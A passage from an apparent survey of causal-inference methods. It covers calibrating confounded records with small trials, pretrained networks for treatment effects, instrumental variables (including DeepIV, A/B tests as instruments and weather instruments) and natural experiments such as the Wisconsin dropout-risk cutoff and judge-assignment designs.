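A hospital may have a trial with a few hundred participants and records on a hundred thousand patients. The records contain enough detail to distinguish many kinds of patient, but the resulting effects may be biased. Kallus and colleagues proposed using the trial only to learn the bias:

1. Fit a model of effects to the records with any method. Its estimate, ω(x), includes the bias from unmeasured confounders.
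2. For each trial participant, compute the transformed outcome Z minus ω(X). At given features, this difference averages to the true effect minus the confounded one, so it estimates the bias with its sign reversed. Fit a linear function of the features, θ·X, to these differences by minimizing Σ (Z − ω(X) − θ·X)².
3. Add the fitted function to ω(x), which amounts to subtracting the bias.

Suppose a drug appears, from the records, to raise recovery by 5 points at age 40, 9 points at 60 and 12 points at 70. A trial that enrolled only people aged 40 to 60 finds effects of 15 points at 40 and 13 at 60, so the records understate the effect by 10 points at 40 and by 4 at 60. Extending a straight line through these two differences to age 70 gives an understatement of 1 point, so the corrected effect there is 13 points.

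The method assumes that the bias follows a straight line, or some other form with a fixed number of parameters, and that the same pattern continues beyond the trial's participants. If the bias in the example stopped shrinking at 60, the true effect at 70 would be 16 points, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Kallus and colleagues argue that this assumption is weaker than the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounders, which implies a bias of zero everywhere, itself a straight line. The method also lets the effects take any shape that the records support, whereas extrapolating from the trial alone requires assuming a shape for the effects themselves.

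The method also requires that the records include the kinds of people who were in the trial, and that taking part in the trial does not change how people with given features respond. The second condition would fail if, for example, participants took their pills more reliably because they knew researchers were watching.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on data from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They had first-grade test scores for 4,218 pupils, of whom 1,805 were in small classes. A random sample of 10% to 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils served as the small trial. To imitate confounded records, the researchers combined pupils from all areas but kept only the lower-scoring half of those in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were. They also deleted the variable for where pupils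 lived. The two-step method predicted effects more accurately than models trained only on the small trial or only on the confounded data. However, the confounding was artificial, and a straight line may not approximate real confounding as well.

Later methods differ mainly in what they assume about the bias. *A Partial Initialization Strategy to Mitigate the Overfitting Problem in CATE Estimation* (2025) first trains a network on the records to summarize people's features, then uses the small trial to adjust the bias in that summary. Armendariz and Huber describe a method by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) that uses cross-validation to choose how much weight to give each source, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. Tests still tend to use artificial confounding. For instance, *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) takes data from STAR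 and an HIV trial, then creates confounding by dropping people according to their outcomes.

Jung and Yang make no assumption about the shape of the bias. They use the records to supply predictions for the doubly robust label, as in the last column of the table above. Since the label averages to the right value for any fixed predictions, confounding in the records can make it noisier but can't bias it. They blend predictions from the records with predictions from the trial, choosing the mix that gives the least noisy label. The records help most when the trial is too small to train good outcome predictions. Jung and Yang also average the effects predicted from the records over the many people in them, which helps when effects vary greatly between people. This averaging can introduce bias if the two populations differ and the weights meant to make them comparable are wrong. On simulated data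 and two standard benchmarks, the combined methods did better than using the trial alone or simply pooling the data.

In exchange for this safety, the method estimates effects only for the trial's population. If nobody over 60 took part, it can't estimate the drug's effect at age 70. Kallus and colleagues' method can, but only by relying on the straight line.

A trial can also show whether the records need correcting. Armendariz and Huber developed a test of whether conditional effects are equal across several studies. If a trial and the records give different effects, the cause could be an unmeasured confounder or an unmeasured difference between the populations that changes how they respond. Armendariz and Huber therefore suggest comparing several trials with each other first. If the trials agree, a later disagreement with the records is stronger evidence of confounding. Agreement among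 trials is less informative if they all took place in similar settings, because an unmeasured factor that modifies the effect could be equally common in all of them and so go unnoticed.

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) offers a test for unmeasured confounding when there is no trial but there are records from several places, such as different hospitals. In each place, the test fits one model of who gets treated and another of how patients fare. It then checks whether the two models' parameters vary together across places. Under the method's assumptions, such a dependence is evidence of an unmeasured confounder, but passing the test doesn't rule one out.

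### Models pretrained on simulated interventions

Simulations provide both potential outcomes, and several groups have used this to train networks that estimate effects from datasets not seen in training. These are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), transformers that take a whole table of data as input and make predictions without further training. *Towards Causal Foundation Model* (Zhang, Jennings and colleagues, 2023) describes an early precursor that learned from many observational datasets how to weight people so that the treated and untreated groups became comparable. It used no simulated interventions and assumed that there were no unmeasured confounders.

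Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, generate each training example from a randomly drawn causal system, a set of variables with equations that compute each one from its causes and some noise. They first run the system unchanged to produce a table of observational data. They then replace the treatment's equation with a fixed value, 0 or 1, and run the system again to get outcomes under intervention. The network receives the observational table, a new unit's features before treatment and the imposed treatment, and training raises the probability it assigns to the simulated outcome. The network has only 7.3 million parameters, and training it on millions of these systems took 48 hours on one graphics card.

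CausalPFN, by Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), builds its training data from real and synthetic tables. The program picks some columns as features and relabels two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the features sets each row's probability of treatment, and the program uses that probability to assign the row to treatment or no treatment. The network receives only the outcome for that assignment and is trained to predict the expected outcome under each action. The treatment probability depends only on the visible features, so no simulated dataset contains an unmeasured confounder.

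Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on five real marketing trials, one of which compared two different emails with no email. They ranked customers by predicted effect and measured how much of the total gain came from targeting the highest-ranked ones first. In the table, the best method for each comparison scores 1:

| Comparison | CausalPFN | X-learner | S-learner | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
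| Men's email | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Women's email | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Criteo | 0.86 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| X5 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Lenta | 1 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Megafon | 0.97 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

CausalPFN has the highest average, but only because of the Lenta trial. Without it, the X-learner would average 0.98, the S-learner 0.96 and CausalPFN 0.94. The scores for the four larger trials come from samples of 50,000 customers, and CausalPFN did worse on the full tables of about a million. Even so, the network came close to methods fitted to each trial, despite having no training on marketing data. But the customers had received the offers at random, so the results don't show whether the network can remove confounding. In their main experiments, Robertson and colleagues used synthetic data and two real datasets for which they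 simulated the correct answers from a widely accepted causal diagram. They report no comparison with a real trial in those experiments.

Stith and colleagues tested the networks on confounded data, using the job-training benchmark. Its simulated outcomes depend only on the measured features, so adjustment can in principle recover the effects. CausalPFN's estimate of the average effect was off by 17% in one version of the benchmark and 24% in the other, compared with 15% and 8% for inverse-probability weighting. Do-PFN was off by almost 90% in both, because it shrank the effects toward zero. CausalPFN took a median of 18 seconds, while tuning and fitting separate models of similar accuracy took half an hour.

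A general-purpose predictor may do as well as one trained specially on interventions. TabPFN, for example, is a PFN that predicts ordinary outcomes. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), a recent version of TabPFN combined with the DR-learner had an error of 0.143 when the measured features were sufficient for adjustment, compared with 0.208 for CausalPFN and 0.360 for Do-PFN. CausalPFN's error rose to about 0.5 in two settings where adjusting for the measured features was not enough.

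One would expect this from CausalPFN's training. The first and third hospitals in the opening example had identical tables, but the treatment worked only at the first. CausalPFN was trained only on simulated worlds like the first hospital, so it should estimate an effect of about 15 points for both. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind converge to the true effects as the table grows if, and essentially only if, the observational data determine the effects in the simulated worlds.

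Do-PFN's simulated worlds include unmeasured confounders. Ideally, the network would spread its prediction over both possibilities, and in synthetic tests its uncertainty was about right. Its best single estimate would still depend on how often the programmers made each kind of hospital appear in the simulations. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the network's performance depends critically on whether the simulated systems capture the complexity of real ones.

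The simulations can mislead even when the measured features are sufficient. When Balazadeh and colleagues trained a network on one family of functions and tested it on another, its uncertainty intervals were much too narrow, although rescaling them with the observed outcomes fixed this in their tests. Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) found that some of the networks have a bias that seems to come from training on simulated worlds with little confounding, and they propose a correction. According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), earlier work had shown at best that the estimates eventually converge, not how the errors behave before then. When the assignment probability is known, the doubly robust label has a guarantee that none of these networks has on ordinary records.

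## What can instrumental variables supply when nobody randomized the action?

The training labels in the last section work best when the action was randomized with known probabilities, but this is often impossible. A government can't force people to join a job-training program, for example, but it can send a letter about the program to a random half of those eligible. People still decide for themselves whether to join, so motivation and other unmeasured factors confound any comparison of participants with non-participants. But the letters are assigned at random, so they can serve as an instrument. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) traces the method to economists of the 1920s, who mostly studied people's choices and rarely had experiments.

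Suppose 20% of people join the program without the letter and 60% join with it. A year later, 42% of the people who got no letter have found work, compared with 50% of those who got one. The letter therefore raised participation by 40 percentage points and employment by 8. If the letter helps people find work only by getting them to join, the 8 points come entirely from the 40% of people who joined because of it. The program must have raised their employment rate by 0.08/0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

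### The conditions, and where the ratio comes from

Let Z be 1 for people who got the letter and 0 for the rest. (In the last section, Z was the transformed outcome.) Let A(1) and A(0) indicate whether a person would join with and without the letter. The calculation requires four conditions:

- *Relevance*: the letter changes how many people join.
- *Independence*: the letter is unrelated to people's potential outcomes and to how they would respond to it, as it would be in a lottery.
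- *Exclusion*: the letter affects the outcome only by changing whether people join.
- *Monotonicity*: the letter puts nobody off joining.

Under these conditions there are three kinds of people, whom economists call always-takers, compliers and never-takers. These success rates would produce the figures above:

| | Share | Joins without letter | Joins with letter | Success without letter | Success with letter |
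|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | Yes | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Compliers | 40% | No | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| Never-takers | 40% | No | No | 30% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 60% | 42% | 50% |

Comparing participants with non-participants would give success rates of 65% and 33%. The difference of 32 points is too large because the two groups contain different mixes of people. The ratio avoids this problem, for the following reasons:

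1. By exclusion, a person's outcome is Y(0) + A × (Y(1) − Y(0)), whether or not they got the letter.
2. By independence, people with and without the letter have the same potential outcomes on average. The difference in their mean outcomes is therefore E[(A(1) − A(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0))].
3. A(1) − A(0) is 1 for compliers and 0 for always-takers and never-takers. By monotonicity there is nobody else, so the expression equals the share of compliers times the average effect on them.
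4. The difference in participation equals the share of compliers. By relevance it isn't zero, so one can divide by it.

Average effect on compliers = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[A | Z=1] − E[A | Z=0])

The third step fails if the letter deters some people from joining. Suppose it persuades 50% of people to join, and the program raises their success rate by 10 points. It deters another 10%, whose success rate the program would have raised by 60 points. Participation still rises by 40 points, but success changes by 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = −1 point. The ratio is then −2.5 points, even though the program helps everyone whose participation the letter changes. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) proves that a valid instrument alone is not enough to identify any meaningful average effect. With a condition such as monotonicity, it identifies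 the average effect on people whose participation the instrument changes.

Of the four conditions, data can confirm only relevance, by showing that participation rates differ between people who got the letter and people who didn't. Independence holds by design if a lottery chose who got the letter. Otherwise, researchers can check whether the two groups are similar in measured characteristics, but not in unmeasured ones. Monotonicity can't be checked because it concerns what the same person would do with and without the letter, and nobody observes both. Imbens considers it plausible when the instrument is an incentive, since few people respond to an incentive by doing the opposite. It is less plausible when, for example, courts assign cases to judges at random, because a judge who is stricter on average may still be more lenient in some cases.

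Exclusion is usually the most controversial condition. Data can sometimes refute it but can't confirm it. For instance, if the outcome is yes or no and the assumptions hold, the letter can't change the success rate by more than it changes participation. If success rose by 50 points and participation by only 40, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. A rise of 8 points in success passes this test, but the same rise could occur even if the letter violated exclusion by including a list of vacancies that helped people who never joined.

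### Whose effect is it?

Imbens illustrates the method with an experiment on flu vaccination, in which researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Among the 2,861 patients in the data, about 31% of those whose physicians got a letter were vaccinated, compared with 19% of the others. The first group also had fewer flu-related hospitalizations (7.8% compared with 9.3%). Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated patients directly suggests that vaccination had no effect, since 8.5% of each group were hospitalized. Using the letters as an instrument gives an estimated effect of −12.5 percentage points among compliers, but the standard error is 9 points, so the data are also consistent with no effect. That standard error is probably too small, because Imbens did not know which patients shared a physician.

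One test of the assumptions also showed a slight violation. If the letters only add people to the vaccinated group, the share of patients who are both vaccinated and hospitalized can't be lower with a letter than without. It was 2.11% with a letter and 2.16% without, a difference small enough to be chance. But Imbens points out that a letter could have violated exclusion by leading physicians to advise high-risk patients to avoid exposure to flu, and many of those patients would have been vaccinated anyway.

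The compliers were only about 12% of the patients, and nobody can tell exactly who they were. A vaccinated patient whose physician got a letter might be a complier or an always-taker. Imbens calculates that the average effect for the whole population could lie between −24 and +64 points, before allowing for sampling error. In the job-training example, the range is −10 to +50 points, because the data contain no always-takers outside the program and no never-takers inside it.

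The economist Angus Deaton wrote that he found it hard to make sense of the average effect on compliers. Judea Pearl asked whether researchers care about this group or study it only because the mathematics allows it. Imbens replied that instruments are for cases where nobody ran a better experiment. If a medical trial had enrolled only men, he argued, researchers should report the effect on men and acknowledge the limitation instead of discarding the trial. He conceded that compliers are a worse case, because researchers can identify the men but not the individual compliers. He recommended reporting both the effect on compliers and the range of possible average effects for the whole population.

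Whether the effect on compliers is useful depends on the decision. It is close to what a government needs when deciding whether to send similar letters in another region. It is much less useful for deciding whether to make the program compulsory, because that change would mostly affect never-takers.

The same calculation applies to the trial mentioned earlier, in which a third of the patients assigned to take a drug never take it. Suppose patients in the other group can't obtain the drug, which guarantees monotonicity. If assignment raises recovery by 10 points, the drug raises recovery by 10/(2/3) = 15 points among those who take it when assigned. But exclusion can fail if patients know their assignment and change their behavior in other ways. Estimating the effect of assignment doesn't require exclusion, which is why the statistician David Freedman argued for analyzing that effect first.

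### Two-stage least squares

When an action has more than two possible values, as a price does, or when there are several instruments, the standard method is two-stage least squares. The first stage uses regression to predict the action from the instruments, and the second regresses the outcome on the predicted action. In the letter example, the first stage predicts participation of 20% without the letter and 60% with it. The second stage fits a line through success rates of 42% and 50% at those two points, and its slope is the same 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. The predicted action varies only with the letter, so people's own reasons for joining can't influence the slope.

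Imbens gives the example of Kathryn Graddy, who collected prices and quantities at New York's Fulton fish market to learn how buyers respond to price. A plain regression can't show this, because prices rise both when fish are scarce and when many buyers turn up. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch but presumably don't change how much fish people want at a given price. On stormy days the log price was 0.34 higher and the log quantity was 0.36 lower. The estimated slope of demand was −1.08 (standard error 0.46), meaning a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity sold by about 1%.

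The method assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the action, and at the same rate for everyone. If effects vary, the estimated slope is still an average of the effects on the people or markets whose actions the instruments change, with more weight on those that respond more strongly. That may be enough for estimating an average effect, but a predictor used to choose actions for different cases needs a more flexible model.

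### Turning the instrument into a training loss

Let X stand for a unit's measured features and f(A, X) for the function to learn. Suppose that

Y = f(A, X) + ε

The error ε contains everything unmeasured that affects the outcome. It may be correlated with the action, but if the instrument is valid its average doesn't depend on the instrument. After absorbing any average that depends only on X into f, this gives

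E[Y − f(A, X) | Z, X] = 0

In the letter example, the equation says that the model's predictions must have the right average among people with the letter and among people without it:

- Without the letter: 0.8 × f(0) + 0.2 × f(1) = 0.42
- With the letter: 0.4 × f(0) + 0.6 × f(1) = 0.50

The solution is f(0) = 0.38 and f(1) = 0.58, a difference of 20 points. Ordinary training, which minimizes each person's squared error, would instead give 33% and 65%, the observed success rates of non-participants and participants. The values 38% and 58% are interventional predictions for the whole population only if the program has the same effect on everyone, because the equation for Y assumes that unmeasured factors don't alter the effect.

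*Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) turned this equation into a way of training neural networks. Its running example is an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. Prices and sales both rise when there is a conference in town, and the airline's data don't record conferences. The instrument is the cost of fuel, which affects prices but presumably not people's wish to travel.

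The first network takes the features and the fuel cost and predicts the whole probability distribution of the price. It needs the distribution because sales may not fall in a straight line. If the price is equally likely to be $100 or $300, expected sales are the average of sales at those two prices, which can differ from sales at $200. The second network is f. For each record, the training program draws prices from the first network's distribution, averages f over them, and minimizes the squared difference between this average and actual sales:

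Σ (y − average of f(a, x) over prices a drawn from the first network)²

The gradient of this loss is a product of two averages, so an unbiased estimate needs two independent sets of draws. Using one set for both minimizes an upper bound on the loss instead. This shortcut did at least as well in Hartford and colleagues' tests and took less computation.

They also simulated a difficult version of the airline problem in which only a picture of a handwritten digit indicated the type of customer. With 20,000 records, DeepIV had a mean squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the same architecture trained on data from a simulated randomized experiment. An ordinary network trained on the confounded records had a much larger error than either.

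Developers can tune both networks on held-out data, using each stage's own loss. If the instrument has no influence on the action, a powerful first network could memorize the action in each training record, which would turn the second stage into ordinary prediction from confounded records. Tuning on held-out data helps prevent this because it would reveal the memorization. Developers can use held-out losses to compare models, but these losses don't measure how far the best model is from the true effects.

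Later methods solve the same equation in other ways, but they still need a valid instrument. *Auto IV* (2021) groups the main approaches into families, including kernel methods, which extend two-stage least squares from straight lines to a very large set of curves, and adversarial methods. In an adversarial method, a second model searches for a function of the instruments and features that predicts the errors Y − f(A, X), and the program adjusts f until no such function remains. DFIV keeps the two regressions but uses neural networks to learn their features. According to *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025), DFIV outperformed versions with fixed features on several benchmarks, and its errors shrink as fast as any method's can, provided that training finds the best solution at both stages.

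### Why small errors grow

The equation constrains only averages of f, and averaging hides detail. Suppose that at any given fuel cost, ticket prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10, and that the true demand curve has a ripple 10 tickets high that repeats every $21. Averaging over prices shrinks the ripple to about 0.1 tickets in average sales at each fuel cost. A program that reconstructs the curve has to magnify this small ripple about 90 times, so an error of 0.1 tickets in the estimated averages becomes an error of 9 tickets in the demand curve.

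Small errors in the first stage can also cause large errors in f. If the first network gets the distribution of prices slightly wrong, the average of f over that distribution will be slightly wrong too, and training may change f a lot to compensate. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. Even with a perfect first stage, small errors in the average outcomes can typically cause arbitrarily large errors in f. Programs therefore restrict f, for example by penalizing complicated curves, which introduces bias if the true curve is complicated.

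Some summaries of f are easier to estimate than f itself, because the details that are hard to recover largely cancel out. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Analysis Without Structural Equations* (2026) gives conditions under which estimates of such summaries avoid the slow learning rates that ill-posedness causes. An airline might therefore be able to reliably estimate the average effect of a fare increase, even if its data are inadequate for predicting sales at every price.

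### Past experiments as instruments

Companies that run many A/B tests have a lot of random variation to use. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, give the example of a video service that wants to know how watching funny, serious or short videos affects users' satisfaction. A single test can't isolate the effect of one kind of video, because getting people to watch more funny videos also changes what else they watch. But past tests will have shifted viewing in many different ways. Each test group can serve as an instrument, even if nobody remembers what the test was about. Two-stage least squares then amounts to regressing the groups' average outcomes on their average viewing, and testing platforms already store those averages.

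This approach has a problem that more tests don't solve. Chance alone makes some groups contain more enthusiastic users, who both watch more and are more satisfied. These differences bring the original confounding back into the group averages. From Peysakhovich and Eckles' formula, the share of the observational bias that remains, however many tests there are, is

chance variance of the group averages / (chance variance + variance of the tests' true effects on viewing)

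Suppose each group has 10,000 users and the tests typically shift viewing by a hundredth of the standard deviation of viewing across users. The two variances are then equal, so half the bias remains. With a million users per group, only about 1% would remain. Effects this small are common in online testing, where companies make many minor improvements.

Peysakhovich and Eckles solve this by ignoring tests whose shift in viewing could easily be chance. This discards most of the data but keeps the strong instruments. To choose how strict to be, they split each test group in half and use average viewing in one half to predict average outcomes in the other. The halves received the same treatment but contain different people, so chance differences between people can't help the prediction. They evaluated the method using shifts in seven metrics from 798 groups in Facebook's A/B tests. They simulated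 the confounding and outcomes so that they knew the true effects. Ordinary two-stage least squares reduced the squared error by over 70% compared with a regression on observational data. Dropping weak tests reduced it further, almost to the level they could have reached if they had known the tests' true effects on the metrics.

Netflix researchers have used the same idea to predict long-term effects from short-term ones. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. A model trained on ordinary records would therefore exaggerate how much a change that increases viewing will improve retention. Their method looks for a function of short-term behavior that predicts the long-term outcome with zero average error in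 every past test group. Squaring a group's average error would count noise as a real discrepancy, so the method splits each group in half and multiplies the two halves' average errors.

Exclusion could fail here too, because a change might affect retention without affecting any short-term metric. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that such direct effects need not invalidate a linear model if they are unrelated, across tests, to the effects on the short-term metrics. Even then, the model predicts only the part of a new test's effect that works through those metrics.

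### Recommender systems and reward models

Hartford and colleagues also applied DeepIV to over 20 million observations from Bing, where advertisers at the top of the page get more clicks partly because they are what the user was looking for. The instruments were earlier experiments that randomly assigned advertisers to different scoring algorithms, which changed their positions. A naive regression estimated that moving from first to second place reduces the click rate by 70%, while DeepIV estimated 12%. Nobody knows the true figure, but DeepIV's results broadly matched those of an earlier study that built its instruments by hand.

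Instruments in recommender systems are less convincing when they come from users' own behavior. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes IV4Rec, which uses people's search queries as instruments to split their exposure to items into causal and non-causal parts. But a person who searches for running shoes is probably more likely to buy them whether or not the site recommends any, so the queries may violate independence. IV4Rec also adds the non-causal part back with a different weight, so its output isn't a pure estimate of a recommendation's effect.

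Even with a random instrument, the estimate may include more than the intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night viewing. For a random group of users, the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. This made users more likely to see the videos but didn't guarantee it. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, apparently because the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content and learned from their response to show them more. If the other conditions held, dividing this increase by the change in exposure would give the effect of exposure on that platform, including the later changes to people's feeds, rather than the effect of the reminder alone.

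Little published work uses instruments to train reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a language model's responses. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using instruments to stop reward models from favoring superficial features such as length or a confident tone, but does not test this experimentally. A related paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), corrects for confounding with a small randomized dataset and uses no instrument.

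The obvious candidates have problems. Randomly assigning raters is useful for studying raters, but as an instrument for the response it violates relevance, because it doesn't change the response, and exclusion, because it changes the rating directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' condition while working may itself shift which response they prefer. Randomly choosing which version of a model writes the response does change the response. But if one version's answers are both longer and more accurate, using the version as an instrument for length would attribute the effect of accuracy to length. Using many versions could in principle separate the effects of several measured features, as many A/B tests can for kinds of video, but the versions would still differ in unmeasured features. Developers don't need an instrument for a feature they can randomize directly.

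### Weak instruments and the case of rain

Any direct effect of the instrument on the outcome is included in the numerator of the ratio, so a weak instrument magnifies it. If the job-training letter raised success by 1 point through its list of vacancies, the estimated effect would be too high by 0.01/0.40 = 2.5 points. If the letter raised participation by only 2 points instead of 40, the estimate would be too high by 0.01/0.02 = 50 points. Weak instruments magnify sampling errors in the same way, but a larger sample reduces those errors without reducing the bias from a direct effect.

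Exclusion can be hard to defend even for an instrument that no person controls, such as rainfall. A 2004 study by Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti used rain as an instrument for income, to estimate how economic shocks affect civil war in Africa. Other researchers have used weather as an instrument for many other variables. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 potential violations of exclusion. He argues that each study provides evidence against the others. If rain affects both income and voter turnout, and both affect an election, then rain can't be a valid instrument for either one alone.

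A count of possible violations can include some that don't matter. A variable that rain affects is harmless if it has no influence on the outcome under study, and some violations are too small to change the conclusion. Heather Sarsons tested the income argument more directly, in a working paper whose abstract appeared on a Harvard blog. In Indian districts downstream of dams, income depends much less on rain than elsewhere. If rain affected conflict only through income, it should have affected conflict much less in those districts, but rain shocks still predicted conflict there.

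Miguel and colleagues had anticipated one objection, that rain might affect fighting by making roads impassable. They found that rainfall shocks had no effect on the extent of usable roads. A World Bank blogger called this suggestive but not definitive, noting that floods in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months. Each check like this can rule out only one path, and only if somebody has thought of that path and can measure it.

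Rain can also fail as an instrument for statistical reasons. Neighboring places tend to have similar weather, and they often have similar trends in politics or income. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows by simulation that such patterns can make standard tests give false positives in up to 99% of cases. One useful check is to repeat the analysis with rain that couldn't have affected the outcome. The paper does this for a study of Norwegian voter turnout, using rainfall on days without an election.

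Imbens defends instruments but argues that researchers need knowledge of the subject to judge exclusion, and that they should consider it separately for each kind of person. In studies that use the US draft lottery as an instrument for military service, he sees little reason for the lottery number to affect the later earnings of a man who would have volunteered anyway. But a man who avoided service by staying in college may have earned more because of the extra education, which would violate exclusion even though the lottery was random. In the fish market, the case for using storms as an instrument is stronger because a specific mechanism links them to supply, and analysts can compare days with similar weather on land to rule out an effect on shoppers.

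## What can natural experiments supply?

The rules institutions use to sort people often create useful variation by accident. For example, a school helps students who score below a cutoff, a county changes its procedures a year before its neighbor does, or a court gives each case to whichever judge is on duty. Researchers call these natural experiments because the rules assign actions almost at random. The assignment is rarely exactly random, so each design needs an assumption to justify treating it as random.

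### A cutoff in a risk score

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used over 40 features to predict each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The system added a margin of error, nearly always 0.03, to the predicted chance and labeled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785. About 11% of students got this label each year, and the department advised schools to attend to them first.

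*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 eighth graders. The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The scores were too pessimistic overall, and more so for white students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. A school that prioritized students with the lowest scores would therefore have reached white students before non-white students with the same graduation rate.

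High-risk students' graduation rate was about 13 percentage points lower than moderate-risk students', but this doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because the high-risk label went to students who were already less likely to graduate. Regression discontinuity removes most of this preexisting difference by comparing students just on either side of the cutoff. A student with a total of 0.784 hardly differs from one with 0.786, but only the first gets the high-risk label.

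Let s be the student's total, c the cutoff and W an indicator of the high-risk label. Using only students within a distance h of the cutoff, one fits

Y = α + τW + γ(s − c) + β(s − c)W

This fits a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff, and τ is the vertical gap between the lines at the cutoff. τ equals the label's effect on the graduation rate at the cutoff if the graduation rate under each label would change smoothly with the score.

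The assumption fails if people can control which side of the cutoff they land on. If teachers knew the cutoff and could lower the scores of students they wanted to help, the students just below it would differ from those just above. This would be hard in Wisconsin, because a statewide model computed the scores. The assumption also fails if something else changes at the same cutoff, such as a school's funding. A third problem is that a curved relationship between score and outcome can look like a jump at the cutoff. Halving h cuts the resulting bias to about a quarter but discards about half the students, which makes the estimate noisier.

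Perdomo and colleagues set h at 0.01, which left 1,888 students. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with a moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that a moderate-risk label raised it by 2.2 points compared with a low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). The warnings may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Earlier randomized trials of warning systems in other schools are no more conclusive about graduation, because they lasted only a year or two. The larger one, in 73 schools, found slightly less chronic absenteeism but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

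The 4.8-point gap is also hard to interpret. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools how to respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. If a counselor with limited time helped high-risk students at the expense of moderate-risk ones, the gap at the cutoff would include the harm to the second group as well as the benefit to the first, and would overstate how much the system raised graduation overall.

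### A change that reaches one group first

Suppose one county starts giving its judges risk scores and a neighboring county doesn't. The share of released defendants who miss a court date falls from 30% to 20% in the first county and from 15% to 10% in the second. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

(20 − 30) − (10 − 15) = −5 percentage points

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the counties and any change that affected both equally. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the scores, the first county's rate would also have fallen by 5 points. But the rate fell by a third in both counties, so if such rates tend to move in proportion, the scores had no effect.

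Parallel trends can also fail if a county adopts risk scores after an unusually bad year, when its rate would have improved anyway, or if it introduces text reminders at the same time. Analysts often check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but the check can't confirm it because nobody sees what would have happened later without the change.

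Without a comparison group, a study cannot separate the effect of a new tool from other changes over time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment in criminal justice. On average, the tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration, equivalent to a fall in the incarceration rate from 50% to 39%. However, more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the strength of the evidence as low.

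### Judges who differ in strictness

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. If some judges release more defendants than others, the assigned judge is an instrument for release, subject to the conditions in the last section.

Suppose strict judges release 60 of every 100 defendants and 9 of those 60 miss court, while lenient judges release 80 and 16 of those miss court. Random assignment makes the judges' caseloads comparable. If lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges would release, the 20 additional defendants account for the 7 additional failures. Their failure rate is 35%, compared with 20% among everyone the lenient judges release. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* applies this design to white and black defendants separately. If judges hold both groups to the same standard, white and black defendants at the margin of release should be equally risky.

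The design can fail if the court steers difficult cases to particular judges, if judges also affect defendants in other ways, such as by ordering drug tests, or if strict judges release some people whom lenient ones would jail.

Even the lenient judges jailed 20 of the 100 defendants, and nobody knows how many of those 20 would have missed court. If all 100 had been released, the total could have been anywhere from 16 to 36. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the records contain outcomes only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. If a model would have rejected an applicant whom a loan officer accepted, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the model would have accepted someone the officer rejected,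 there was no loan and no record. The outcomes of similar people who got loans can be used to estimate the missing outcomes only if there are no unmeasured confounders, such as something the officer noticed in an interview.

### The bail study

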